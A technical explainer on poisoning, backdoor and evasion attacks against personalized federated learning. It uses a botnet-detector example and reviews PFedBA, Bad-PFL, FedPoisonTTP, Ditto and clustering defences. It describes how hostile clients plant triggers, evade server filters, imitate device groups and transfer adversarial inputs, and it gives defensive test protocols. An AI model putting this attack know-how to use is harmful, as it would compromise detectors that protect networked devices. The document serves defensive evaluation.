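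Fan and colleagues' results are more favorable to FedBN. On CIFAR-10, Neurotoxin succeeded 80.53% of the time under plain averaging and 59.48% under FedBN. For DBA, an attack that divides its trigger among several hostile clients, the rates were 92.41% and 31.33%. Private normalization layers thus gave partial protection against these older attacks. An operator of a fully connected botnet detector first has to check whether the model has any normalization layers to keep private.

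### What the botnet test leaves open

In the N-BaIoT experiments, the backdoor made the detector classify any traffic containing the trigger as "gafgyt combo", one kind of attack traffic from the Gafgyt family of botnet malware. Attack traffic with the trigger would therefore still set off an alarm, although with the wrong description, and ordinary traffic with the trigger would set off a false alarm. The main experiment does not show botnet traffic passing as harmless, which is what a botnet's operator would want.

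Lyu and colleagues also varied the target class and reported success above 80% throughout, but they do not name the classes in their discussion. Ordinary traffic could be an easier target than "gafgyt combo" because every private classifier learns to recognize it. It could also be harder if attack traffic differs greatly from ordinary traffic in most of the 115 numbers. The test has to use ordinary traffic as the target class to find out.

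The experiment also let PFedBA directly overwrite 23 numbers in each record, which an attacker could not do on a network. These numbers are statistics that software calculates from packets, such as averages and variations over time. An attacker can change them only by sending different packets, and one change usually affects several at once. Some of the optimized trigger values exceed 18 or even 26. If the researchers had scaled the data to a standard spread, as is common, such values would lie far outside normal traffic and a simple range check could reject them. The results show that the model can learn such a backdoor, but not that malware could produce the trigger and still function.

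### PFedBA against defences

On N-BaIoT, defences largely stopped the plain attack but not PFedBA. In the table, Multi-Krum, trimmed mean, DnC and FLAME are server filters, while Neural Cleanse and NAD clean the model on the device. The first three columns of results are for FedRep, and the last gives the range across all ten methods.

| Defence | No attack | Plain attack | PFedBA | PFedBA, all methods |
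|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% | 61.0% | 100% | 82.7–100% |
| Multi-Krum | 16.1% | 24.2% | 100% | 78.4–100% |
| Trimmed mean | 14.9% | 30.5% | 100% | 74.1–100% |
| DnC | 17.1% | 34.4% | 100% | 82.2–100% |
| FLAME | 18.0% | 20.5% | 98.6% | 79.3–100% |
| Neural Cleanse | 12.2% | 26.1% | 94.6% | 70.2–94.6% |
| NAD | 12.3% | 45.1% | 93.7% | 71.4–98.6% |

Under FLAME, the plain attack added only 2.5 points, so an operator who tested FedRep with this filter and a plain attack would have considered the system safe. FLTrust, which compares updates with one the server computes from its own clean data, did no better against PFedBA. On N-BaIoT, PFedBA succeeded at least 97.8% of the time under every method.

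Fan and colleagues found PFedBA much less effective than Lyu and colleagues did. Against FedRep on CIFAR-10, it succeeded 42.36% of the time after clients had reset their classifiers, and 31.88% after a cleaning method that reconstructs the trigger and makes the model unlearn it. They attribute the second result to PFedBA's use of one fixed trigger, which is easier to reconstruct. Lyu and colleagues tested different defences, so the results don't contradict each other. But researchers who present a new attack have little reason to tune an older one for comparison, so a low score for the older attack is weaker evidence of safety than a low score after a serious attempt to make it work.

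### Natural features as the trigger

Bad-PFL, Fan and colleagues' own attack, exploits the features of the target class, which honest clients also train their models to recognize. A generator, a small neural network that the attacker trains against the common model, adds a faint pattern that the model associates with the target class. A second faint pattern disturbs the features of the input's true class. Each pattern changes a pixel by at most 4 of 255 brightness levels, and the combination differs from image to image. Honest training cannot easily remove the response to this trigger, because the model needs the same features to recognize real members of the target class.

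A Bad-PFL attacker needs full control of its own clients but no access to the server or to honest clients. When ten of 100 clients were hostile on CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded 82.22% of the time against FedBN and 97.95% against FedRep. Fine-tuning for 45 steps on clean local data only lowered these rates to 80.12% and 97.01%, but it cut Neurotoxin's success against FedBN from 59.48% to 18.35%. Resetting the classifier under FedRep left Bad-PFL's success rate at 88.82%, which is consistent with the attack's reliance on the target class's natural features, since a fresh classifier learns them again.

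Taking the median of the updates was the most useful server filter. It reduced the attack's success rate to 50.52% for FedBN and 77.21% for FedRep, but clean accuracy fell by about 6 and 10 points, respectively. A filter that keeps only the sign of each combined change reduced the success rate to between 20% and 25%, but it made the model useless by lowering clean accuracy to below 35%.

The averages again hide differences between clients. Under FedRep, the attack success rate was below 90% for only two clients. Under FedBN, it was below 84% for a quarter of clients, below 90% for half and below 96% for three quarters. If these figures come from the same run as the 82.22% average, the least affected quarter must have averaged 59% or less. Fan and colleagues suggest that private normalization gives clients different features, so the attacker's generator works poorly for some clients.

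The attacker also has to compute a new trigger for every input, which requires a copy of the common model, the generator and some computing power. Fan and colleagues needed about 0.07 seconds to compute triggers for 32 images on a graphics card. A hijacked camera would be much slower, but malware could send the work to another machine. They tested only on images and do not show how to turn the faint patterns into packets.

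### A backdoor or an evasion attack

Bad-PFL has features of both a backdoor and an evasion attack. Hostile clients poison the training, but the trigger also uses weaknesses the model may have had without the poisoning. The difference matters to an operator because filtering updates can stop a backdoor but not evasion.

Fan and colleagues reply to this objection in the preprint but not in the conference version. They acknowledge that they craft the disturbing pattern much as a standard evasion method does, but argue that evasion attacks look for weak directions in an existing model, whereas Bad-PFL aims to plant a backdoor in the model. They also argue that Bad-PFL acts during training, while evasion takes place when the model is in use.

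The reply describes the procedure correctly but does not settle how much the poisoning contributes. Bad-PFL also computes its patterns when the model is in use, and together the patterns can change a pixel by up to 8 of 255 levels, a common limit in research on evading CIFAR-10 models. According to the paper, training on natural data inevitably embeds the backdoor, which implies that even a clean model would respond to the patterns.

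Bad-PFL's trigger still needs to be tested on models that nobody has attacked. Fan and colleagues ran such a test only with the triggers of Neurotoxin and another older attack. Those triggers succeeded about 10% of the time, but they have no natural connection to the target class, so we can infer little about Bad-PFL from the result.

With a single hostile client among 100, Bad-PFL still reached 94.01%, which suggests it doesn't need much poisoning. Neural Cleanse, which looks for a class that is suspiciously easy to trigger, gave Bad-PFL's target class an anomaly score of 2.2, compared with an average of 1.9 for other classes and 5.8 for Neurotoxin's target class. Fan and colleagues regard the low score as evidence of stealth, but a model without any planted backdoor would also look normal.

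However, poisoning does seem to add to the attack's success. With 200 clients under FedRep, the success rate rose from 85.87% with ten hostile clients to 98.48% with 20. A mixture of evasion and backdoor fits these results best, but the proportions are unknown.

The same question applies to PFedBA, which begins by searching for a trigger that fools a clean model. Lyu and colleagues report success rates without an attack but do not state which trigger they used. If it was not the optimized one, those rates underestimate what an attacker could achieve without any poisoning. This is a real possibility on N-BaIoT, because a clean detector might also make mistakes when a fifth of its input takes extreme values.

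### What a fair test must include

To separate the contributions of poisoning and evasion, an operator needs four runs with the same clients, data and training schedule:

1. All clients are honest, and the test adds an arbitrary fixed trigger to their records.
2. All clients are honest, but the attacker searches for the best trigger against the finished common model.
3. Hostile clients plant a simple backdoor with the fixed trigger.
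4. Hostile clients use an attack designed for personalization and optimize the trigger during training.

The searches in the second and fourth runs should have the same amount of data and computing time, and the same limit on how far they may change an input. Suppose the second run reaches 90% and the fourth 98%. Even a perfect filter for hostile updates would then lower the attacker's success by only 8 percentage points, and the operator would do better to work on resistance to evasion. If the second run instead reaches 10%, nearly all the danger comes from training, and filters are worth using. Applying the trigger from the fourth run to the honest models of the first also shows whether one ready-made trigger would work on devices that never received a poisoned update.

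For the botnet detector, the target class must be ordinary traffic. The operator should alter packets, recalculate all 115 numbers and confirm that the malware still works. If that is too difficult at first, the operator can start by changing the numbers directly, but should treat the result as an upper estimate and repeat the test with a range check.

The number of hostile clients and the way the server selects them should follow the threat model. In the published tests, 10% of clients are hostile, a share between that of a single opened camera and that of all 20 cameras of a flawed product model. Success at 10% does not show what happens at 1%.

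A comparison of personalization methods is fair only if they use the same learning rate and number of local passes, or if the operator tunes each method for clean accuracy before introducing an attacker. The operator should also inspect an actual upload to see which parameters leave the device. This would reveal a version of FedBN that sends every parameter to the server. Tests of FedRep should include clients with different starting classifiers and clients with few records of the target class.

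The operator should test each defence without an attacker, to measure how much it reduces accuracy, and against an attacker who knows about it. The operator should also measure attack success again after the devices have adapted to new data, and try triggers several weeks old. If the old triggers still work, removing the compromised client from training will not end the attack.

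## Deciding how much clients should learn from one another when some are hostile

Untargeted poisoning lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs, so a client can measure the harm on its own records, which it cannot do with a backdoor. A client can also avoid the harm by training alone, so collaboration has to give better results than that. Adopting more of the shared model increases both what a client gains from honest clients and what it can lose to hostile ones.

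### Blending two estimates

Suppose a thermostat estimates a single number, such as its usual traffic level. It has few records, so its own estimate has an expected squared error of 0.05. The common estimate draws on so many records that its random error is negligible, but it is off by a fixed amount $b$ because other devices behave differently. If the errors are independent and the thermostat gives the common estimate a weight of $w$, its expected squared error and the best weight are

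$$E(w) = 0.05\,(1-w)^2 + b^2 w^2, \qquad w^* = \frac{0.05}{0.05 + b^2}.$$

At $b = 0.2$ the best weight is 0.56, and the error falls to 0.022. If an attack raises $b$ to 0.5, the best weight is 0.17 and the error is 0.042.

| Weight on the common estimate | Error at b = 0.2 | Error at b = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (training alone) | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| 0.17 | 0.036 | 0.042 |
| 0.30 | 0.028 | 0.047 |
| 0.56 | 0.022 | 0.087 |
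| 1 (common estimate only) | 0.040 | 0.250 |

Most of the damage comes from keeping the old weight. During the attack, a thermostat that stays at 0.56 does much worse than one that trains alone, while a weight of 0.30 beats training alone with or without the attack. In general, collaboration reduces error at any weight between zero and twice the best one, because the error curve is a parabola that starts at 0.05, the error of training alone, and returns to 0.05 at twice the best weight.

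With the best weight, the thermostat would never do worse than it does alone. But that weight depends on $b$, and the thermostat can measure only the gap between the two estimates. The random error in its own estimate, typically about 0.22, is larger than a bias of 0.2, so a single gap is weak evidence of whether an attack is under way.

In Ditto, a weight of $w$ corresponds to a penalty of $\lambda = w/(1-w)$ in this one-number case. The best λ is 1.25 before the attack and 0.2 during it.

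### The theory of partial collaboration

*Fine-Tuning Personalization in Federated Learning to Mitigate Adversarial Clients* (Allouah, El Mrini and colleagues, 2024) extends this reasoning to a system in which $f$ of $n$ clients, fewer than half, are hostile and can send anything. The honest clients use a robust aggregation rule of quality κ to combine what they receive, which means that the squared distance between the rule's output and the honest average is at most κ times the honest clients' own spread. At best, κ is roughly proportional to $f/n$.

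When each client estimates an average from its own records, the weight that minimizes their error bound is

$$w^* = \frac{V}{(1+\kappa)V + b_i^2 + \kappa\Delta^2}.$$

Here $V$ is the error of the client's own estimate, apart from a factor that is close to 1 when there are many clients. The distance between this client's true value and the honest average is $b_i$, and $\Delta^2$ is the mean of $b_i^2$ over all honest clients. When κ = 0, the formula reduces to the thermostat example.

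For 100 clients with $V = 0.05$ and $b_i^2 = \Delta^2 = 0.04$, the best weight is 0.56 with no hostile clients, 0.49 with 10, 0.42 with 20 and 0.19 with 40. These figures use $\kappa = f/(n-2f)$, as Allouah and colleagues do in their comparison. Even if all honest clients had the same true value, the weight would be at most $1/(1+\kappa)$, because honest estimates would still vary by chance and hostile clients could pass off false estimates as part of that variation.

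In simulations with 600 clients and 20 records each, the best measured weights followed the same trends as the formula. The hostile clients reversed the sign of the values they sent. When 150 clients were hostile, a well-chosen weight halved the error compared with each client training alone.

For classification, the main theorem bounds a client's expected loss above the lowest loss it could reach on its own data. Leaving out a term that vanishes as training continues, the bound is

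$$\frac{5L\kappa G^2}{\mu^2}\,w^2 \;+\; 2w\,\Phi \;+\; 4\beta\sqrt{\frac{\left(1-w+\frac{w}{h}\right)^2}{m}+\frac{w^2}{mh}}.$$

The first term is the damage that hostile clients can do. It grows with $G^2$, a limit on how much honest clients' gradients differ. $L$ and $\mu$ describe the curvature of the loss. The second term is the error from learning on different data, where Φ is a limit on how differently a model can perform on this client's data and on the honest clients' data as a whole. The third term is the error from having few records. Each client has $m$ records, there are $h = n - f$ honest clients, and β is larger for more flexible models. Full collaboration with 100 honest clients cuts this term about tenfold.

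The damage term depends on the square of $w$, so halving the weight cuts it to a quarter. Dropping constants and logarithms, Allouah and colleagues get an approximate best weight of

$$w^* \approx \frac{\sqrt{D/m} - \Phi}{(f/n)\,G^2},$$

limited to the range from 0 to 1, where $D$ measures how flexible the model is. Suppose $D = 10$, $m = 1{,}000$, $\Phi = 0.06$ and $G^2 = 1$. The weight is 0.4 if 10% of clients are hostile and 0.2 if 20% are. With 4,000 records per client, the square root falls to 0.05, which is less than Φ, so the client should train alone however few attackers there are. These values are too rough to use as settings, but they show that a device should rely less on others as it collects more records.

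The proof assumes that each loss function has a single minimum, which is not true of neural networks, and that records are independent. The algorithm also requires a lot of computation and communication, because every client sends its model to all the others and gets a gradient back from each. With 100 clients, that means 9,900 gradients per step. Allouah and colleagues acknowledge this and present the method mainly as a tool for analysis.

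They also tested it with 20 clients, using logistic regression to recognize phishing and a small convolutional network to recognize handwritten digits. When nine clients were hostile, full collaboration scored below 50% on the clients' own test data, despite a strong server filter. When three or six were hostile and clients had few digit images, partial collaboration did better than either full collaboration or none. The results support the direction the theory predicts, even for a network that doesn't meet its assumptions, but the only attack tested was sign reversal. Whether the results carry over to penalties like Ditto's, to private layers or to clustering remains open.

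### Ditto's robustness claim

Li and colleagues made the best-known claim that personalization itself protects against poisoning. Averaged over their datasets and attacks, their method, Ditto, was about 6 percentage points more accurate than the strongest defence for a single shared model. That comparison leaves out devices that each train alone, which they also measured. The table shows average accuracy on honest devices for FEMNIST, a dataset of handwritten characters.

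| Attack | Hostile share | Training alone | Common model | Ditto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 62.8% | 80.4% | 83.4% |
| False labels | 20% | 62.0% | 77.3% | 80.2% |
| False labels | 80% | 60.7% | 57.4% | 67.2% |
| Random updates | 80% | 60.7% | 63.6% | 67.5% |
| Enlarged updates | 10% | 62.2% | 51.7% | 68.5% |
| Enlarged updates | 20% | 62.0% | 31.4% | 61.3% |

Ditto's accuracy lead over devices training alone shrinks from about 21 percentage points without an attack to 6 when 10% of devices send enlarged updates, and disappears at 20%. On Fashion-MNIST, the lead disappears when half the devices send them, with 87.3% accuracy for Ditto and 87.6% for training alone. Ditto limited the damage well in these tests, but under the strongest attacks devices gained no accuracy by taking part.

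The way the devices chose λ helped. Each device used its own validation records to choose among 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 under a strong attack, and among 0.1, 1 and 2 otherwise. The researchers assumed that each device already had information on whether the attack was strong, but a real thermostat would have to work this out for itself.

The theory behind Ditto covers a milder threat than an operator should plan for. In a one-number problem with $K$ devices, $K_a$ of them hostile, and $n$ records per device, Li and colleagues prove that the best penalty is

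$$\lambda^* = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\cdot\frac{K}{K\tau^2 + \frac{K_a}{K-1}\left(\tau_a^2 - \tau^2\right)},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the noise in each record, $\tau^2$ is the variance of honest devices' true values and $\tau_a^2$ that of hostile ones. With $\sigma^2/n = 0.05$, $\tau^2 = 0.04$ and 100 devices, the best λ is 1.25. If ten are hostile and their variance is 100 times the honest one, it falls only to 1.14. The hostile values lie on both sides of the honest average and mostly cancel out.

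The errors of ten cooperating attackers would not cancel out. If each sends a value 3 too high, only 1.5 standard deviations in the same example, the common estimate rises by 0.3. For a thermostat that was already 0.2 below the common estimate, $b$ becomes 0.5 and the best λ falls to 0.2. Allouah and colleagues likewise object that Ditto's theory covers only linear regression and random noise.

Later experiments were less favourable to Ditto. In *FedCAP*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) made 30% of clients hostile and tested several personalization methods on images and on motion data from 36 users' devices. They concluded that Ditto is not robust across different kinds of uneven data and attack. In their preliminary tests on two image datasets, Ditto was no better than simple fine-tuning even without an attack. They were presenting a competing method, and their clients had only a few hundred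 records each, so the result does not refute the original measurements, but it does show that an operator cannot assume Ditto's FEMNIST results will carry over.

The two groups also disagree about adding a server filter. On FEMNIST with 10% of devices sending enlarged updates, the Ditto researchers raised accuracy from 69.5% to 81.3% by limiting the size of each update. Li, Wang and colleagues found that combining Ditto with a median or trimmed mean made Ditto perform worse in most cases they tried. The results may differ because a size limit keeps every honest update, while a median can ignore those from rare devices.

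Other personalization methods don't offer the same protection by default. When half the FEMNIST devices trained on false labels, Per-FedAvg scored 60.4%, below the 62.7% for devices training alone, while Ditto scored 76.7%. On CelebA, a set of face photographs, Per-FedAvg did better than Ditto, scoring 75.6% to Ditto's 72.1%.

When 20% of devices attacked by sending enlarged updates, training the personalized models alongside the common one worked better than fitting them afterwards. Li and colleagues suggest that the common model is still useful early in training, before the attack corrupts it. A device can keep some of that benefit only if it stores its personalized model between rounds.

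### Imitating a group to influence it

So far, every client has blended its own model with the same shared model. Clustering and similarity weights let a thermostat learn mostly from other thermostats, which lowers $b$ and makes more collaboration worthwhile, but they also give a hostile client a reason to imitate a thermostat.

In FedCAP, the server measures the cosine similarity $s_{ki}$ between the updates of clients $k$ and $i$, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. It then builds a separate starting model for each client $k$, in which every other client $i$ has a weight proportional to $e^{a s_{ki}}$. The number $a$ sets how strongly the server favours similar clients.

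The setting of $a$ that best excludes dissimilar attackers also gives the most influence to an attacker that passes as similar. Suppose a thermostat trains with two other honest thermostats, six cameras and one hostile client. Its similarity is 0.9 to each of the other thermostats and 0.1 to each camera. With $a = 0$, each of the nine clients gets 11% of the weight that the thermostat gives to others. With $a = 10$, a hostile client that imitates a thermostat well enough to reach a similarity of 0.9 gets 33%.

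Cosine similarity also ignores the size of an update. On CIFAR-10 with enlarged updates, two defences that rely on it, FLTrust and a clustering method, scored 20.67% and 17.24%, while a simple median scored 82.38%. FedCAP scored 84.10% because it measures all updates from one reference point, which changes the apparent direction of an enlarged update, and because it permanently removes clients whose updates grow too large. It also scored between 84% and 85% against three attacks that keep hostile updates within the normal spread. But those attacks imitate honest clients as a whole and do not target a particular group by imitating it.

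Some systems let clients choose partners by testing their models and comparing the average loss. *Defending Against Diverse Attacks in Federated Learning Through Consensus-Based Bi-Level Optimization* (2024) explains how a hostile client with more data can defeat this. Suppose an honest neighbour's botnet detector misclassifies 10% of each of the 11 kinds of traffic. A hostile gateway has trained on many more records and misclassifies only 1% of ten kinds, but all of the eleventh. Its average error on an even mix is also 10%, so the two models look equally good. Testing each kind of traffic separately would reveal the failure on the eleventh, if the device has records of that kind.

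An attacker can also enter a group by behaving well. *MUDGUARD* describes an attacker that controls several clients and has one of them follow the rules so that the server groups it with honest clients. The paper treats this as a privacy threat, but the same client could later start sending harmful updates. It would have to keep those updates similar enough to the rest of the group's that the server doesn't move it to another group.

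Two theoretical results limit the damage hostile group members can do. *Provably Personalized and Robust Federated Learning* (Werner, He and colleagues, 2023) estimates each group's centre by drawing a ball around the current estimate. Updates inside the ball count in full, while those outside are replaced by the current estimate and so don't move it. A hostile client therefore has to stay inside the ball to have any influence. In a one-dimensional case with ten honest thermostats and five hostile clients at the edge of the ball, the estimated centre settles half a radius from the true one. With as many hostile clients as honest ones, the shift could reach the full radius.

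The guarantee requires well-separated groups and few hostile clients relative to the smallest group. Its error bound contains a term that grows with both the hostile share and the distance between groups. Greater separation makes clients easier to group, but in this method it comes with a larger ball, so an attacker can be farther from the center and still be inside it.

In the clustering method that Tao and colleagues analyse, hostile clients and honest devices that choose the wrong group count against the same allowance. The limit of 1.25% hostile clients for the thermostat group therefore holds only if every honest device chooses the right group. If their mistakes take up half the allowance, the limit falls to about 0.6%. Such mistakes are more likely when devices have few records or the groups are similar.

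Clients can be put in the wrong group without any attacker. Werner and colleagues give an example with two clients whose ideal values are −0.5 and 0.5, and two starting models at −1.5 and 0. Both clients choose the model at 0, and their updates cancel, so they stay in the same group permanently. An operator who finds a camera grouped with thermostats should therefore repeat the grouping from other starting models before concluding that an attack caused the error.

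Direct experiments on imitation are scarce. In the closest study, by Vo and colleagues, a few compromised clients made the server put honest clients in the wrong groups, but this tested confusion between groups more than imitation of one. *RobustPFL* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) weights clients by the similarity of their layers and reports strong results against false labels, poisoned updates and free-riding. The method also beat having each client train alone on the N-BaIoT traffic. Because the attacks tested were general-purpose, the results don't show how well the weighting would work against an attacker that studies thermostats first, and an operator has to test that on its own system.

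### Poisoning models that keep adapting

Clients that share the changes made to their models after deployment face the same choice. Iftee and colleagues' FedPoisonTTP attack targets such clients. The attacker controls one client and sees only the common model. It limits how much it alters each input and the size of its updates to avoid detection.

The attacker first predicts how the shared model will change by averaging its recent updates and subtracting the attacker's own estimated contribution. It corrects this prediction when the next model arrives. It then searches for small changes to its inputs that would make the predicted model wrong on clean data, while keeping the inputs' internal features close to normal. Adaptation without labels relies on the model's own predictions, so misleading inputs make its errors worse, and averaging the clients' models spreads those errors to other clients.

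The tests used CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C, which contain blurred, noisy or otherwise degraded photographs in 10 and 100 classes. There were two adaptation methods. Tent makes the model's predictions more confident, and CoTTA changes more of the model than Tent does. The table shows honest clients' accuracy.

| Adaptation | Sharing | 10 classes, no attack | 10 classes, attack | 100 classes, no attack | 100 classes, attack |
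|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 56.51% | 56.66% | 54.28% | 53.24% |
| Tent | None | 81.08% | 80.97% | 68.59% | 67.18% |
| Tent | Plain averaging | 81.19% | 77.95% | 68.13% | 55.15% |
| Tent | FedAMP | 81.19% | 78.02% | 68.15% | 55.39% |
| CoTTA | None | 81.78% | 78.45% | 66.24% | 61.73% |
| CoTTA | Plain averaging | 81.61% | 74.82% | 65.94% | 50.67% |
| CoTTA | FedAMP | 81.61% | 74.95% | 65.95% | 50.94% |

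Comparing the columns with and without an attack overstates the harm. Clients that share nothing cannot be poisoned by others, yet with CoTTA their accuracy also fell by 3.3 and 4.5 points. Part of that drop may arise because the figures without an attack cover all ten clients, while those with an attack cover only the five honest ones. During the attack, clients that share are 3 to 4 points less accurate than clients that don't with 10 classes, and 11 to 12 points less accurate with 100.

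The table also shows that sharing was not worth the risk in this test. Without an attack, sharing gained a tenth of a point in one case and lost slightly in the other three, so the best degree of collaboration was about zero. With CoTTA and 100 classes, clients that shared during the attack did worse than those that never adapted. FedAMP, which gives more weight to similar clients, lost nearly as much as plain averaging. This is some evidence that weighting by similarity does not stop poison made to resemble normal data.

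The threat model describes one hostile client, but in these experiments five of the ten clients were hostile, and each had half of its inputs poisoned. Accuracy fell further when clients adapted on batches of 10 images instead of 200, but the smaller batches also raised the number of sharing rounds from 75 to 1,500, so either change could be the cause. Iftee and colleagues tested only image data and did not test a robust aggregation rule. An attacker with complete knowledge of the model did only about half a point more damage, so hiding information from attackers would help little.

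### Setting the degree of collaboration

An operator can choose the setting by experiment:

1. Train a model on each client's own records alone, and measure it on later records that it has not seen.
2. Train the personalized system at several degrees of collaboration, including zero. For Ditto, this means several values of λ. For private layers, it means different splits, and for similarity weights, different values of $a$.
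3. Repeat the runs with the hostile clients from the threat model. Include attackers that all push in the same direction and attackers that imitate the smallest group.
4. Compare each type of device with its own baseline. Reject settings at which any type does clearly worse than alone during an attack, and choose the one that does best without an attack among those that remain.
5. Keep the model trained alone on the device where memory allows, and repeat the comparison as new records arrive.
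6. Decide separately whether to share changes that the model makes after deployment. Leave sharing off unless it brings a measurable gain.

In the thermostat example, applying the fourth step would rule out a weight of 0.56 and favor 0.30 over 0.17. An operator who thinks attacks are likely could reasonably prefer 0.17.

Small devices need help with the comparison. With 100 test records, a measured accuracy of 80% can easily be off by 8 points, so a device's own choice of λ may reflect chance. The operator can pool results from devices of the same type, or give devices with few records a cautious preset, as Li and colleagues did. A gateway can do more than a small device, and could use held-out records to learn how much weight to give its own model's answers and the common model's. The attacker in the work of Zhang and Ye does this with several models. An honest gateway would have less information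 than the attacker, because the attacker knows how it poisoned the common model.

Collaboration is probably too strong if a device's personalized model does worse than a model trained on that device alone, or if accuracy drops whenever a new common model arrives and recovers with local training. A rising average can hide this if accuracy improves on cameras but falls on thermostats. Frequent group changes suggest a problem with the grouping, which lowering λ will not fix.

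Collaboration that is too weak is harder to notice. If a device is tested only on its own records, training alone will tend to look better, because those records contain none of the attacks the device has not yet encountered. FedRep's failure on classes missing from a client's data is an example of this. The operator should therefore also test each device on kinds of botnet traffic that only other devices have recorded. If the common model detects them and the personalized model does not, the device is learning too little from the others.

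## Testing whether one client's model can be used to fool the others

A client can attack other clients without poisoning the training. It trains honestly, receives a good model, and uses that model to find altered inputs that the other clients' models also misclassify.

Suppose malware sends 20 kilobytes per second, and an attacker has opened one camera and can read its detector. With the common model from the earlier example, every device raises an alarm above 11 kilobytes per second, so malware that slows down to 11 goes undetected on all of them. If each device's model is fully fitted to its own data, the camera raises an alarm above 13 and the thermostat above 5. Malware sending at 13 goes undetected on the camera, but the thermostat detects it.

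A real detector has many inputs, so the attacker has to search. For a record $x$ of class $y$, the attacker looks for the small change δ that most increases the loss of its own model $f_a$:

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon} L(f_a(x+\delta),\,y).$$

The attack transfers to a victim's model $f_v$ if $f_v$ also misclassifies the perturbed input $x+\delta$. When all clients share one model, the attacker can check this on its own copy. With personalization, the attacker's and victim's models are related but not identical, so an input that fools the attacker's model may not fool the victim's.

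The server has nothing to detect during training because the client's updates come from real records and unmodified software, so they pass both filtering and attestation. An attacker needs only one client, however many others take part.

### The first measurements

Kim and colleagues were the first to measure these attacks between clients. They divided CIFAR-10 unevenly among 40 clients and had every client attack every other. They used FedEM for personalization, with each client mixing three common models. They also tested attacks by an outsider who trained a separate federated model from a different random start. The table shows the victims' accuracy, so a low figure means a successful attack.

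| Training | Ordinary inputs | Altered by a participant | Altered by an outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common model | 93% | 0% | 2% |
| FedEM | 76% | 13% | 21% |
| Separate | 38% | 33% | 38% |

These figures come from the 2023 conference version. The 2022 preprint reported 0%, 10% and 38% for attacks by participants, and 81%, 84% and 52% for ordinary inputs. Both versions rank the three kinds of training in the same order of resistance, but they differ on how personalization affects accuracy. FedEM was slightly more accurate than the common model in the preprint and 17 points less accurate in the conference version.

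Separate training looks robust partly because its models were inaccurate even without an attack. On Fake News, a dataset of news articles, the choice between methods was easier because the common model was the least accurate both without an attack (61%) and under attack (0%). FedEM and separate training performed similarly, with accuracies of 76% and 79% without an attack and 26% and 23% under attack.

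The researchers built the uneven data from three underlying distributions and configured FedEM for three, which favours the method. On the other hand, they altered the attacker's records but measured ordinary accuracy on the victim's. A personalized model may misclassify another client's records even when they are unaltered, so the attack may not account for all of the fall from 76% to 13%.

More personalization generally made clients harder to attack. When clients trained the finished common model further on their own data, attacks transferred less well, although accuracy on unaltered inputs eventually fell. When three attacking clients with different kinds of data averaged their alterations, they fooled more FedEM models than one client could alone.

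Keeping some layers private may not prevent evasion attacks. In a small test with eight clients and a five-layer network, Kim and colleagues made victims' models predict a chosen wrong class 82% of the time when clients shared two layers, 94% with three and 90% with four. Ordinary accuracy was only 43% with four shared layers, so the test is weak evidence about a well-trained FedRep system, but it gives no reason to assume that a private classifier stops evasion.

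### The distance between decision boundaries

A decision boundary is where a model's answer changes from one class to another. To explain their results, Kim and colleagues measured how far apart two clients' boundaries lie. They start from a record $x$ and take the direction $d$ that leads to an altered input that fools the attacker's model. If $N_d(f,x)$ is how far the record has to move in that direction before model $f$ changes its answer, the distance between the boundaries is

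$$I_d = \big|N_d(f_a,x) - N_d(f_v,x)\big|.$$

For malware that sends 20, the direction is "less traffic". The camera's boundary is 7 away and the thermostat's is 15 away, so $I_d$, the difference between the two distances, is 8. Under the common model both boundaries are 9 away, so $I_d$ is 0. On CIFAR-10 the average $I_d$ was 0 for the common model, 4.5 for FedEM and 24.0 for separate training, which matches the order of their resistance.

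The distance $I_d$ does not account for which boundary is closer. If the attacker opens the thermostat instead, the malware has to slow to 5, and at 5 it passes on the camera too. The attack transfers perfectly, although $I_d$ is still 8. The distance also fails to predict a result in the paper's appendix. On CelebA, the average distance was larger for FedEM than for separate training (12.8 against 8.6), but FedEM's accuracy under attack was lower (13% against 19%). An operator can use the distance to investigate a result, but should measure transfer directly.

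### Why comparisons with centralized training differ

Fan and Chen found, through theoretical analysis and experiments with the most common personalization methods, that personalized systems are more vulnerable than centralized ones. On several benchmark datasets, malicious clients used their local models to craft inputs that significantly reduced the accuracy of other clients' personalized models. Kim and colleagues use a different baseline, a common model that every participant holds and not a model trained on pooled data, so the two findings don't contradict each other.

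A third comparison shows that hiding the model on the device is only a partial defence. *Towards Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Federated Learning* (Li, Gao and Wang, 2024) reports that a shared federated model was harder to fool than a centralized one when both were equally accurate on ordinary images. Its attackers also behaved honestly during training, but the software hid the federated model from them, so they pooled their own data and trained a substitute. With the data of 5% of clients, 70% of the altered images that fooled the substitute also fooled the federated model, and with 7% of clients the figure was 80%.

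The attack is much stronger when the attacker has a federated model. Any client that can read the model it receives has one. In another test, alterations made using a centrally trained model transferred to a federated one 71.9% of the time, while those made using a federated model transferred 99.8% of the time.

This attack is not by itself a reason for the operator of the botnet detector to switch to centralized training. If the maker installs one centrally trained detector on every camera, an attacker who opens a single camera again has complete knowledge of the detectors on all the others. For this attack, who can read a copy of the finished model matters more than where it was trained.

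Fan and Chen propose a defence that combines random noise on the inputs, "input-scaled trace regularization" and "parameter sensitivity maximization". The noise disrupts alterations that depend on exact values. The other two change training, probably to make the loss respond less sharply and to make differences between clients' parameters matter more. A test of this defence should include an attacker who knows about the noise and searches for alterations that still work on average.

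### Similar data makes the attack easier

Xiong and colleagues ask which clients an attacker is most likely to fool. They study FedProx, whose penalty against drift during local training has the strength μ. If $x'$ is an altered input and $p_a(c)$ and $p_v(c)$ are the shares of class $c$ in the attacker's and the victim's data, their proof leads to

$$\big|L(f_a(x'),y)-L(f_v(x'),y)\big| \le \iota\eta \sum_{c}\big|p_v(c)-p_a(c)\big| \sum_{l=0}^{m-1} b^{\,l}\,G_l, \qquad b = 1-\eta\mu+\eta\gamma.$$

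Here η is the learning rate, $m$ is the number of local steps, and $G_l$ is the largest gradient at step $l$, counting back from the last step. The constants ι and γ limit how fast the loss and its gradient change with the parameters. The formula above corrects two slips in the printed theorem. The printed version adds the signed differences in class shares, which always gives zero, and has a plus sign where the proof has a product.

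If two clients have a similar mix of classes, the bound is small, and an input that fools one model should also produce a high loss on the other. A larger μ also lowers the bound because it keeps the models closer together. The penalty in Ditto should have a similar effect, so a high λ probably makes evasion easier as well as letting more poison through.

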